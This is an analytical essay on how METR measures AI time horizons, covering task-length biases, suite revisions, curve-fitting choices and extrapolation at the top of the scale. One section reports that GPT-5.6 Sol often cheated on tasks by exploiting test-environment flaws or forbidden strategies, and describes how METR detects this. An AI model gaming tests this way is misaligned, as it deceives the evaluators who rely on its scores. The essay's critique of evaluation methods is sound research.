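Nguyen and Fithian fitted an IRT model to all 228 tasks in METR's second suite, TH1.1. The model estimated each task's difficulty from the AI results and allowed a nonlinear relationship between difficulty and human time. The curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task is only slightly harder for AI than a 2-minute one. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller gain in ability than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

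This is a failure of the interval property, and METR's choice of unit makes it possible to detect. Lord argued that nothing in the answers supports one spacing of the ability scale over another. Human time gives the spacing a meaning from outside the test, so it is possible to test whether equal multiples of time are equal steps in difficulty. The result depends on accepting the IRT model's units, but the flat stretch also appears in the raw success rates of six AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, METR's curves nearly coincide with the bent ones.

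Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the abilities from their IRT model without converting them into time. After a simple rescaling, these matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR's numbers therefore seem to be a good measure of how models rank in general ability on these tasks and how far apart they are. Interpreting the numbers as minutes is doubtful, at least between 2 and 30 minutes.

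### Timing only the people who succeed

Of 558 timed attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, 286 succeeded. METR uses only the successful times for HCAST, which makes long tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose half of all skilled people would need more than eight hours for a task, with times that typically vary by a factor of two. If everyone stops at eight hours, only the faster half finish, and METR would rate the task at the geometric mean of their times, about 4.6 hours. That rating would underestimate a model that passed the task.

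Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this bias and say it is worst for long tasks, where the success rate is often below 50%. They left out the failures partly because measuring how people's chance of success grows with time would take many more attempts. They also thought many failures had causes that don't apply to models. Some people lacked the right expertise, and others gave up for no clear reason. The payment scheme encouraged contractors to guess quickly or abandon a task when they expected to earn more on another.

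The original paper also reports a 50% horizon for people, calculated as it is for models, by counting failures and fitting the same curve. It is about 1.5 hours, although one might have expected about eight, since METR paid people for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues consider the figure artificially low because of the incentives. Taken literally, it would mean that o3 had already matched skilled professionals on these tasks.

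*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that this imperfect human record is still a better standard than a fixed success rate. People's success rates fall as tasks get longer, so requiring 50% at every length holds models to a standard that people don't meet. Measured against human success rates instead, models would match people in roughly 2026 or 2027. The objection to a fixed standard is sound, but if people failed because they had better-paid work to move on to, matching their success rate would be weak evidence that models match their ability.

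The time a task takes also depends on how well the person knows the material. When METR gave contractors several real problems from its own code, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the employees who maintained it. One problem took an employee 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The models' success rates fitted the contractors' times much better than the employees'. METR therefore recommends reading a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or freelancer, and says its times probably overestimate how long an expert would need in an ordinary job.

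Other conventions have smaller effects. Kwa estimates that using the ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would increase task lengths by about 25%. Treating a failed attempt as evidence that the task takes longer than the time spent on it would also increase them, and hiring the very best engineers would reduce them.

### Witkin's objection to the sample

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, considers the human times the weakest part of the method. The HCAST team recruited engineers mainly through the professional contacts of METR employees. The 97 HCAST tasks had 286 successes, about three per task, and the same people worked on several tasks. Witkin argues that nobody can generalise from so few people, drawn from one social network, to software engineers as a whole. He adds that METR paid the engineers it recruited $50 to $100 an hour, so slower work earned more.

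How much this matters depends on whether the reader needs the horizon itself or its doubling time. With three people per task and times that vary by a factor of two, a task's estimated length would typically be off by a factor of about 1.5. But these errors are random and largely cancel out over a hundred tasks. Kwa and colleagues added random noise of a realistic size to every task's length and found little effect on the trend. The error from recruiting through one network, however, doesn't cancel out. If METR's contacts are twice as fast as typical engineers, every horizon is half of what a typical sample would give. The doubling time would stay the same as long as they are twice as fast on tasks of every length.

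The pay scheme gave people reasons to work quickly as well as slowly. According to the figures Witkin cites, engineers who succeeded at a task received a bonus of half their hourly rate multiplied by the task's average time, and the fastest received a further bonus at the full rate. On a task that took four hours on average, the fastest engineer therefore earned an extra four hours' pay. Working slowly would have earned more only for someone with little chance of being the fastest. METR itself complained that the incentives led people to give up too soon.

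Kwa, answering for METR, says that the choices were reasonable judgement calls and that consistency matters more than the exact convention. The slope of the long-run trend was the main result, and he does not claim to know any one model's horizon precisely. This answers Witkin's criticism as it applies to the trend, but not as it applies to the horizon lengths themselves. Someone who reads a two-hour horizon as two hours of a typical engineer's work is relying on a sample that METR did not design to be typical.

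METR's measure is also most vulnerable to criticism on consistency, because the source of the human times changes with the length of the task. Employees timed the shortest tasks, contractors timed most of those in the middle, and most of the longest have no measured time. TH1 contained 14 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured times for six of them. TH1.1 contains 31 such tasks, and METR had measured times for only five.

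The remaining task lengths are expert estimates or times from people who were checking that the task worked. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes one such case. No contractor completed the contributor's task under timed conditions, so METR's main evidence for its length was the hours reported by a tester the contributor had recruited. Both earned more if the tester reported more hours. The contributor distrusts this arrangement, despite trusting the tester's honesty. The incentive to report more hours would make long tasks look longer, while timing only successful attempts makes them look shorter, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

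Kwa replies that task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, so even an error that grows with length would barely change the long-run doubling time. He also relays his colleague Tom Cunningham's point that wrong lengths for the long tasks could distort estimates of how much progress sped up in 2025. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon on TH1.1 was 320 minutes, about 13 doublings above GPT-2's but only six above that of 2024's GPT-4o. A factor-of-two error at the top of the scale is one doubling, which is a small part of the growth since GPT-2 but a sixth of the doublings since GPT-4o.

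### From TH1 to TH1.1

In January 2026, METR replaced TH1 with TH1.1. METR added 73 tasks, all from HCAST, and removed 15. It changed the wording, scoring or human time of 53 others and left 102 unchanged, for a total of 228. Many of the changes corrected tasks that were confusing, badly scored or easy to cheat on. METR also re-estimated the horizons of 14 models.

A school testing agency would have used the unchanged tasks to convert new scores to the old scale. METR made no conversion, because an hour of human time should represent the same difficulty in both suites. The revision tests that assumption. If human time measures difficulty, a model's horizon should stay about the same when the tasks change.

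| Model | TH1 horizon (minutes) | TH1.1 horizon (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

These models rank in the same order on both suites, but the gaps between them differ. GPT-5's horizon was 16 times as long as that of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 on TH1 and 59 times as long on TH1.1, although neither model had changed. The two models came out 21 months apart, so the implied doubling time between them fell from 5.2 months to 3.6. The improvement from the first GPT-4 version to the second was more than 50% on TH1 but almost disappeared on TH1.1.

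Some of the movement could have come from new software, because METR switched at the same time from Vivaria, its own system for running the tests, to Inspect, a system from the UK AI Security Institute. To check, METR ran three models with every combination of tasks and software. The horizons, in minutes, were:

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
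|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

The software made little difference on the new tasks but mattered more on the old ones. Switching to either the new software or the new tasks lowered GPT-4o's horizon by about a third. For o3, the new software lowered the horizon and the new tasks raised it. METR concludes that most of the changes came from the tasks and from chance variation between runs. The software can't explain the change for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, because METR ran the new tasks for that model on the old system shortly before OpenAI withdrew the model.

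The two GPT-4 versions fell furthest, perhaps partly because their horizons lie in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that human time predicts difficulty poorly. If 5-minute and 20-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI, the point where a model's success rate crosses 50% depends heavily on which tasks are in the suite. Having few tasks can have a similar effect at longer horizons. *How to game the METR plot* points out that TH1 had only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range that mattered most for the leading models of 2025.

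The new horizons generally lie within the old 95% confidence intervals, but this is less reassuring than it seems because those intervals allow for a completely new set of tasks, while TH1 and TH1.1 share most of their tasks. METR acknowledges this, and thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty because it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

The effect on the trend depends on the period. For models released since 2024, the doubling time fell from 109 days to 89, which raises yearly growth from about 10-fold to about 17-fold. For models since 2023, it fell from 165 days to 131. For models since 2019, it stayed at 196 days, but METR reused the old horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of running them on the new suite. The unchanged figure therefore shows that the long-run trend can stay the same when later models' horizons change, but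 it doesn't test the lower end of the scale. The sets of models also differ slightly, so the tasks may not account for the whole change in the shorter trends.

TH1.1 gave a shorter doubling time for recent models because METR had changed its measuring instrument. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post about the release, called the faster estimates the most relevant news in it, but treated seven months as METR's old doubling time, though that figure covers the whole period since 2019 and had not changed. TH1.1 may well be more accurate than the previous version, since it has more tasks and fewer faulty ones, but its figures were still provisional. In March, METR (2026) corrected a fitting mistake, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

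METR has published the data for both suites, so an analyst could run a sharper test by estimating each model's horizon twice with the same software, once from the 102 unchanged tasks and once from the 73 new ones. If GPT-4 or GPT-5 had clearly different horizons on the two sets, an hour of human time would not represent the same difficulty in both, and METR would have to link its suites through shared tasks, as school testing agencies do.

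## Three models at the upper edge of METR's tasks

In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest time horizon on METR's chart, at 11 hours and 59 minutes. Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were later even harder to measure. All three models were tested on TH1.1, which has 228 tasks, none longer than 30 hours.

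### A curve that runs past the last task

A note on modelling choices that METR published in March implies an 80% horizon of about 1 hour and 10 minutes for Opus 4.6. The 50% horizon is about ten times as long, whereas Kwa and colleagues had found ratios of four to six for earlier models. Because this ratio equals 4^(1/β), it gives the slope β of the fitted curve:

β = ln 4 / ln(719 minutes / 70 minutes) ≈ 0.6

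The logistic curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic time scale, so if success falls from 80% to 50% over a tenfold increase in task length, it must fall from 50% to 20% over the next tenfold increase. On this curve, the 20% point for Opus 4.6 is about 120 hours, or three working weeks, four times the length of the longest task.

On this curve, Opus 4.6 has a 56% chance on an eight-hour task, 46% on a 16-hour task and 37% on a 30-hour task. TH1.1 contains 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but only five of 16 hours or more. No task tests the curve below 37%. METR has plenty of results on both sides of the 50% point for a model with a horizon of an hour or two, but its results for Opus 4.6 are mainly on the short side, so the rest of the curve is based on the logistic formula.

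The confidence interval reflects only part of this uncertainty. METR computes it by randomly drawing from about 80 families of similar tasks, then from the tasks in each family and the attempts at each task, and refitting the curve to each draw. A draw can omit or repeat the longest tasks, so the interval does reflect how much the estimate depends on a few tasks. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have produced an estimate of eight hours or 20. But no draw can contain a 50-hour task, because the suite has none, so the upper limit of 66 hours is an extrapolation.

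### How passing more easy tasks can lower the estimate

In March, METR corrected a fitting mistake that had made the slope of every curve slightly too shallow. Its program had subtracted a penalty that grew with β². METR now gives the fit so much weight that the penalty no longer matters, and this change lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

A shallower curve lengthens a strong model's horizon because most of the model's results come from tasks shorter than the horizon. The curve has to fit those results, and a shallower one then reaches 50% at a longer task length. For example, if a model passes 70% of three-hour tasks, its 50% horizon is just under nine hours with a slope of 0.8 and just over 12 hours with a slope of 0.6. A shallower curve shortens a weak model's horizon, because most of that model's results come from tasks longer than the horizon.

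Failures on easy tasks also flatten the curve. The less likely a failure is under the curve, the more it reduces the fit. A failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 50% lowers the log-likelihood, the program's measure of fit, by 0.7 points. A failure on a task with a predicted rate of 99.9% lowers it by 6.9. If a model fails a few one-minute tasks, the program can avoid most of that loss by choosing a shallow curve, which predicts more failures on easy tasks. There are so few long tasks that a shallow curve fits them with little loss.

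METR measured the size of this effect by changing Opus 4.6's results to perfect scores on all tasks shorter than 15 minutes. The 80% horizon rose from about 1 hour 10 minutes to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The altered curve starts above the original and drops below it between five and six hours, where both give about a 60% chance of success. At 30 hours, the altered curve gives a 24% chance instead of 37%.

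The altered Opus 4.6 did at least as well as the real one on every task, yet it received a shorter horizon, which is undesirable in an ability scale. If METR held the slope fixed, extra successes could only lengthen the horizon. The same change made little difference to the other models' 50% horizons, probably because they failed enough of the long tasks to keep their curves low at those lengths.

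### Five tasks that anyone can read

About 15% of the tasks in TH1.1 are public, so a model could have been trained on them and their solutions. They are one of the 66 very short tasks, 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks and all five RE-Bench tasks, which are open-ended research engineering problems. When METR removed the public tasks and refitted the curves, most models' 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%, in either direction. Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours and 11 minutes.

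The RE-Bench tasks account for nearly all of the drop. On the four that Opus 4.5 had not always passed, the average success rate rose from 25% to 97% with its successor, Opus 4.6. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that Opus 4.6 had memorised them. METR also notes that Opus 4.6 is unusually good at this type of task, where the aim is to make a program or a trained model perform as well as possible.

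If that explanation is right, the scores are legitimate, but the horizon is still hard to interpret. Opus 4.6 may have a horizon of 12 hours on a suite with five optimisation problems and seven hours on one without them. There is no particular reason to think either suite represents software work as a whole. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty in its estimates.

### What noisy task lengths do to the top of the scale

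Kwa and colleagues found that random errors in task lengths hardly affect the long-run trend, but such errors can still distort the position of a model at the edge of the suite. METR estimated from tasks with several timed attempts that 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. The factor is four for tasks whose length is only an expert's estimate, which includes most of the longest tasks.

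At the top of the range, such errors tend to inflate a model's score. Suppose a suite has many tasks that actually take eight hours and few that take 32. A task rated at 16 hours is then more likely to be an overrated eight-hour task than an underrated 32-hour one, so a model that passes it is more likely to get too much credit than too little.

METR estimated the damage in two ways. It first set the length of every task above eight hours to eight hours. This shortened recent models' 50% horizons by only 10% to 15%, and some remained above eight hours. METR takes this as a sign that tasks with greatly overestimated lengths aren't responsible for the long horizons. That seems right, but the result also shows how far the method extrapolates. A 10% to 15% cut leaves Opus 4.6 with a horizon of more than ten hours, even though no task in the adjusted set is longer than eight.

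In the other method, METR added random errors to the task lengths and refitted the curve, repeating this 200 times at each level of added noise. More noise produced longer horizons on average. METR then extended this relationship backward to estimate the horizon without any noise. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was 7 hours and 38 minutes, a reduction of 36%.

The corrected figure is very uncertain because nobody can observe data with less noise than they already contain. When METR added about as much noise as it thought was already present, the horizon sometimes stayed the same and sometimes rose by 150%. METR can't rule out a true reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%. The correction gave a horizon of 5 hours and 20 minutes when applied to the private tasks alone.

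All these variants give estimates inside the original interval of 5 to 66 hours, which METR finds somewhat reassuring. But nearly all of them are below the original estimate of 12 hours, so 12 hours is not the middle of a balanced range. Results on tasks longer than 30 hours could still raise the estimate.

### Which curve to use

The logistic curve is a convenient choice, and other curves fit METR's data about as well. When METR tested several curves on task families left out of the fitting, a logistic curve with one slope for all models predicted best, as Nguyen and Fithian also found. That curve gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 8.3 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1.6 hours. Opus 4.6's failures on easy tasks would flatten a curve fitted to it alone, but the shared slope also reflects the other models, whose own curves are steeper.

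METR also tried a curve that caps the success rate at 99.5%, since even people occasionally fail trivial tasks. This change lowered the estimate only to about 11.2 hours, perhaps because Opus 4.6 fails more than 0.5% of short tasks.

Another family of curves comes from survival analysis, the study of how long things last before they fail. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed the simplest version in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*. Ord (2025) assumed that a model has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work that a task contains. Success then declines like a radioactive substance:

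P = (1/2)^(t/h)

A model with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The formula also lets us calculate every other horizon from the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is about a third as long, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

Hamilton (2026) tested the assumption of a constant failure rate by adding one parameter, κ (kappa), which gives a Weibull curve:

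P = (1/2)^((t/h)^κ)

When κ is 1, this is Ord's formula. When κ is below 1, the failure rate declines as tasks get longer. Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9, and about 0.37 for the human testers. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted this result and withdrew his hypothesis of a constant rate.

Hamilton reads the result as a sign that a model becomes less likely to fail once it has survived the early part of a task. METR's data can't show this, because they record how long each task takes people and whether the model passed, but not where a failed attempt went wrong. Ord had noted in 2025 that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern. Even if the failure rate is constant within each task, the successes on long tasks come mostly from the easier ones, so the average rate appears to decline. Differences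 in skill between people could produce the low human value in the same way.

The table compares the curves for Opus 4.6. The first three rows follow from the 50% and 80% horizons in METR's note. The last row applies Ord's original formula to a 12-hour half-life.

| Curve | 99% horizon | 80% horizon | 50% horizon | 20% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, own slope | 19 seconds | 1.2 hours | 12 hours | 120 hours |
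| Logistic, common slope | 2 minutes | 1.6 hours | 8.3 hours | 44 hours |
| Weibull | 8 seconds | 1.1 hours | 11 hours | 61 hours |
| Constant failure rate | 10 minutes | 3.9 hours | 12 hours | 28 hours |

The constant-rate formula overstates the 80% horizon about threefold, which supports Ord's decision to drop it. The other three curves are much harder to tell apart. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and the logistic for seven others. After METR's correction for noisy task lengths, the 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 is 7.6 hours on the logistic curve with separate slopes, 7.9 on the logistic with a common slope, and 6.8 on the Weibull. Part of the curves' disagreement near the middle therefore seems to come from that noise, but they still diverge widely at 99% and 20%.

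### How reliable is 80%, and what about 99%?

People who delegate work to an AI model usually need it to succeed more than half the time, so the 80% horizon seems more useful to them than the 50% horizon, but analysts disagree about it even more. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* reanalyses METR's results with an IRT model that lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. For one leading model, apparently Claude Opus 4.5, it estimates an 80% horizon of about 110 minutes on tasks of average difficulty for their length, but only about 5 minutes on tasks picked at random. METR's own estimate was 42 minutes.

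Differences in difficulty matter at an 80% success rate because the rate has more room to fall than to rise. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of success, or odds of 4:1, on a task of some length and average difficulty. If half the tasks of that length are easier, with odds 16 times as high, the model's chance on them is 98%. If the other half are harder by the same factor, its chance is 20%, and the overall success rate is 59%. If the model's chance on the average task is 50% instead, the same spread gives 94% and 6%, which still average to 50%.

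The success rate on a randomly picked task is what matters to somebody delegating work, but the five-minute estimate is probably too low. A statistician who works with METR replied that the reanalysis treats errors in the estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty, which exaggerates the spread. His model, which handles the estimated lengths separately, gave 80% horizons about twice METR's. METR's simple curve also reflects the spread, contrary to what the reanalysis first claimed, because the fitted curve becomes shallower when tasks of the same length differ in difficulty.

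METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. In a note for METR on the method's limits, Thomas Kwa estimates that measuring them would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. A simple calculation gives the same number, since a model that passes all 300 tasks has a failure rate below about 1% on similar tasks, at the 95% confidence level. Covering TH1.1's range takes nine groups if task lengths within each group differ by at most a factor of four, so measuring reliability throughout would take 2,700 tasks instead of 228. Distinguishing the logistic curve from the Weibull at the easiest end would take even more. Hamilton estimates 10,000 to 20,000 tasks if the failure rate there is around 0.01%.

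The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults. If 2% of them rejected correct solutions, a model that never made a mistake would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would be zero. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found serious faults in at least 16% of that benchmark, so a rate far below 1% would be hard to achieve. The tasks would need to be diverse too, because three hundred variations on a few problems could leave out the kind of task that the model fails in actual use.

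METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. This is weaker support than it may seem, because METR's curve has only two parameters. The 50% and 80% horizons therefore determine the 99% horizon, regardless of how models perform on the easiest tasks.

### Mythos Preview and the use of a lower bound

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours (95% interval 8.5 to 55 hours). METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* repeats METR's reason, that only five of the 228 tasks are that long.

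Five tasks are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. If a model passes three of them, its true rate on similar tasks could be anywhere from 15% to 95%. METR added far longer tasks in November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

"At least 16 hours" means that METR's best estimate of Mythos Preview's horizon is at or beyond the length where METR stops trusting its estimates. The true horizon could be shorter than 16 hours. The interval includes 8.5 hours, and it leaves out the uncertainty about task lengths that might have inflated Opus 4.6's estimate by half.

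A lower bound can still provide evidence that a model has crossed a threshold within the test's range. If a safety policy requires extra precautions once a model has an even chance of completing tasks that take a person a working day, the interval supports taking them, because even its lower limit is above eight hours. But if the policy's threshold were 40 hours, the result could not show that Mythos Preview was below it, because 40 hours is beyond the test's range.

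The same applies to the pace of progress. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about three hours. If the leading horizon had reached at least 16 hours by May 2026, it must have doubled at least every 3.7 months on average, which would be clearly faster than the long-run trend since 2019. If it had reached only 8.5 hours, the doubling time could have been six months, which would be close to that trend. Neither calculation allows for the uncertainty in GPT-5's horizon.

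Mythos Preview is also difficult to compare with Opus 4.6, because their intervals overlap almost entirely. But such comparisons are more precise than the separate intervals suggest. The same tasks tend to be hard for different models, so a set of tasks that is too easy raises both horizons. Kwa therefore expects somewhat smaller errors in relative comparisons than in the horizons themselves, though he still sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous leader.

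### GPT-5.6 Sol and the treatment of cheating

In June 2026, METR (2026) reported three very different horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol from the same runs. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested in its standard harness. It counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a flaw in the test environment, or uses a strategy the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended.

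| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the results to a bathroom scale that reads 130 pounds when a person is barefoot and over 3,000 when they wear boots. The comparison conveys why METR distrusted the numbers, but these horizons measure different things, unlike two readings of one person's weight.

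METR usually counts cheating as failure. The resulting horizon describes how well a model completes tasks by permitted means when it could also cheat. That is useful to someone who needs work done within the rules, but it mixes ability with a tendency to take shortcuts. Sol might have solved some of the tasks honestly if no shortcut had been available, so two equally able models could receive different horizons if one cheated more often.

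If cheating counts as success, the score measures something closer to the ability to get a passing grade. Human time then no longer measures difficulty, because a shortcut may take a model the same effort whether the honest solution takes a person one hour or twenty. Success hardly declines as tasks get longer, and the fitted curve reaches 50% only far beyond the longest task. A horizon of 270 hours obtained this way doesn't mean that Sol could do seven weeks of a programmer's work.

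Discarding the attempts is a neutral compromise only if the remaining attempts are representative, and they probably aren't. If Sol cheated mainly where it was stuck, discarding those attempts removes likely failures and makes the model look more able than it is. Discarding attempts also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative about the horizon.

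What Sol would have scored without cheating depends on how it would have done on the tasks where it cheated. The estimate of 11.3 hours assumes that it would have failed all of those attempts, and the estimate of over 270 hours assumes that it would have passed them all. The true figure is presumably between the two, if METR caught all the cheating. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, which human reviewers then check. METR counts any cheating attempt that this process misses as an ordinary success.

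METR adds that the cheating rate can depend on the prompts and the wording of the tasks. A clearer instruction might therefore change Sol's horizon without changing its ability to write software. This is one of the two threats to validity that Messick named. Adding more long tasks wouldn't remove it, because METR would also have to close the loopholes and rerun the affected tasks.

Transformer places Sol's 11.3-hour result roughly level with Opus 4.6 and below Mythos Preview. That ranking has little support, because the intervals overlap and Sol cheated at a higher rate. METR doesn't consider any of its numbers for Sol a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

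METR nevertheless concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models at software and research tasks, and that it would not make fully automated AI research possible. It based this on other benchmark scores and on the long-term trend. The scores are direct evidence about Sol, even though OpenAI, its developer, supplied them. The trend is much weaker evidence, because the horizon it predicts does not depend on how Sol performed on the tasks. OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication, although METR says the review did not alter its conclusions.

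## Longer tasks and real work: can the time horizon be extended?

The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reported that in May 2026, METR could still use its second task suite, TH1.1, to distinguish a much more capable AI model from existing ones, but could no longer measure the size of the difference. METR needed longer tasks, and on 20 November it published results from a third suite, TH2, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America, the update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones. The appendices to the METR report cover its difficulty estimates, diagnostics for the time horizon and the modelling behind a separate index, MCI.

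### A horizon of about one working week

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon of the leading models doubles about every 3.6 months. If the one-week figure is a 50% horizon, the measure METR usually leads with, Astra would still fail about half of such tasks. The two figures are consistent, since GPT-5 had a horizon of about three hours in August 2025, and a rise to 40 hours by Astra's release 13 months later amounts to one doubling about every 3.5 months.

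It is harder to say whether progress has sped up. The new doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days. For models released since 2024, METR had found 109 days with TH1 and 89 days with TH1.1, so the new figure could mean steady progress compared with the first or a slowdown compared with the second. Compared with the seven months that Kwa and colleagues found for the whole period since 2019, the pace seems to have nearly doubled. Newsroom America's figure of four months for the original chart fits only the more recent models, so using it as the baseline would make the change look small. The switch from TH1 to TH1.1 changed the doubling time by 20 days, so a difference of that size between two suites is weak evidence that progress itself has changed.

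The lengths of the longest tasks are also uncertain, because timing people on them is expensive. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours. At $100 an hour, the top rate METR paid its earlier testers, timing three people on one month-long task would cost about $50,000, and more if some of them gave up. Estimating the lengths is much cheaper, but the estimates can all be wrong in the same direction. If the long tasks take people half as long as METR thinks, Astra's horizon is 20 hours instead of 40, and the doubling time since GPT-5 is 4.7 months instead of 3.5.

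Even accurate task lengths may not measure difficulty. A task can be long because it requires the same simple step a thousand times, which may be no harder for an AI model than doing it ten times. Nguyen and Fithian found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for models than 2-minute ones. They recommend publishing diagnostic plots with any horizon, especially when a suite grows to include longer tasks. These plots show how much harder tasks become for models as human time increases. If the curve were flat between 10 and 40 hours, a small improvement in ability could raise a model's horizon from 10 hours to 40.

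### What an automatic check leaves out

METR can make tasks longer without making them more like real work. Witkin quotes METR's list of ways its early tasks differed from real ones. A program scored every task, which left less room for open-ended problems and value judgments. No task involved other people or AI agents, few required careful use of a limited resource, and very few had penalties for mistakes. Lee adds that in real workplaces the goal may change during the work, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good.

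In his note for METR, Thomas Kwa gives a reason to expect automatically scored tasks to overstate how well AI models do real work. AI developers train their models by rewarding them for passing automatic checks, and any task that METR can grade automatically could be used for this training. To avoid the overestimate, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the AI developers do, which Kwa considers hard. He also mentions a possible selection bias, because benchmark developers mostly write tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in one or two years.

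The link between length and difficulty also varies by field. METR applied its method to other kinds of work and found similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the physical world at about two minutes. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance software jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price, which should roughly reflect the hours of work, didn't correlate with the models' success rate, and Kwa says he still doesn't know why.

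METR's November report includes tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The accounts of the first task are hard to reconcile. Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models were "clearly below the bar" a year ago, but Faisal writes that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work. METR may have used more than one standard, since a design can meet a minimum requirement without being worth running. The ratings show an improvement that doesn't appear in the count of useful designs, because that count is still zero. A count of zero is also weak evidence if the sample is small. If METR's staff had scored 20 designs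 and found none useful, up to 14% of similar designs could still be useful, at the 95% confidence level.

No program can check a rating of a philosophical argument, so people have to supply the standard. If experts often disagree, even an excellent judge can't agree with all of them, so the highest attainable score is below 100% by an unknown amount. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the METR report, expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

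The results suggest that Astra can do about half of the week-long technical tasks that are self-contained and that a program can check. This is a narrower claim than "a week of human work", because Astra may be unable to choose a research question or judge an argument, even when that would take a person much less than a week.

### OpenAI's record of its own research

Two days before METR's report, OpenAI published *Research acceleration*, which includes figures on how well coding agents do the work its researchers assign to them. Coding agents are AI models that write and run programs on their own. Between March and October 2026, the agents' estimated success rate without human help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

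METR chooses its tasks in advance, whereas OpenAI's researchers assign tasks because they need the work done. OpenAI then estimates both how long a person would have taken and whether the agent succeeded. Success can be hard to judge. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

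An hour may also represent different amounts of work in the two datasets. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its employees, so if OpenAI's estimates describe its own researchers, who know their code well, a two-hour task at OpenAI might count as 10 to 36 hours on METR's scale.

Success also varies widely with the type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of assignments to monitor training runs, 35% of assignments to launch them, and 25% of assignments to write inference software, which runs trained models. For broader categories of work, TechRadar reports success rates between August and October of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

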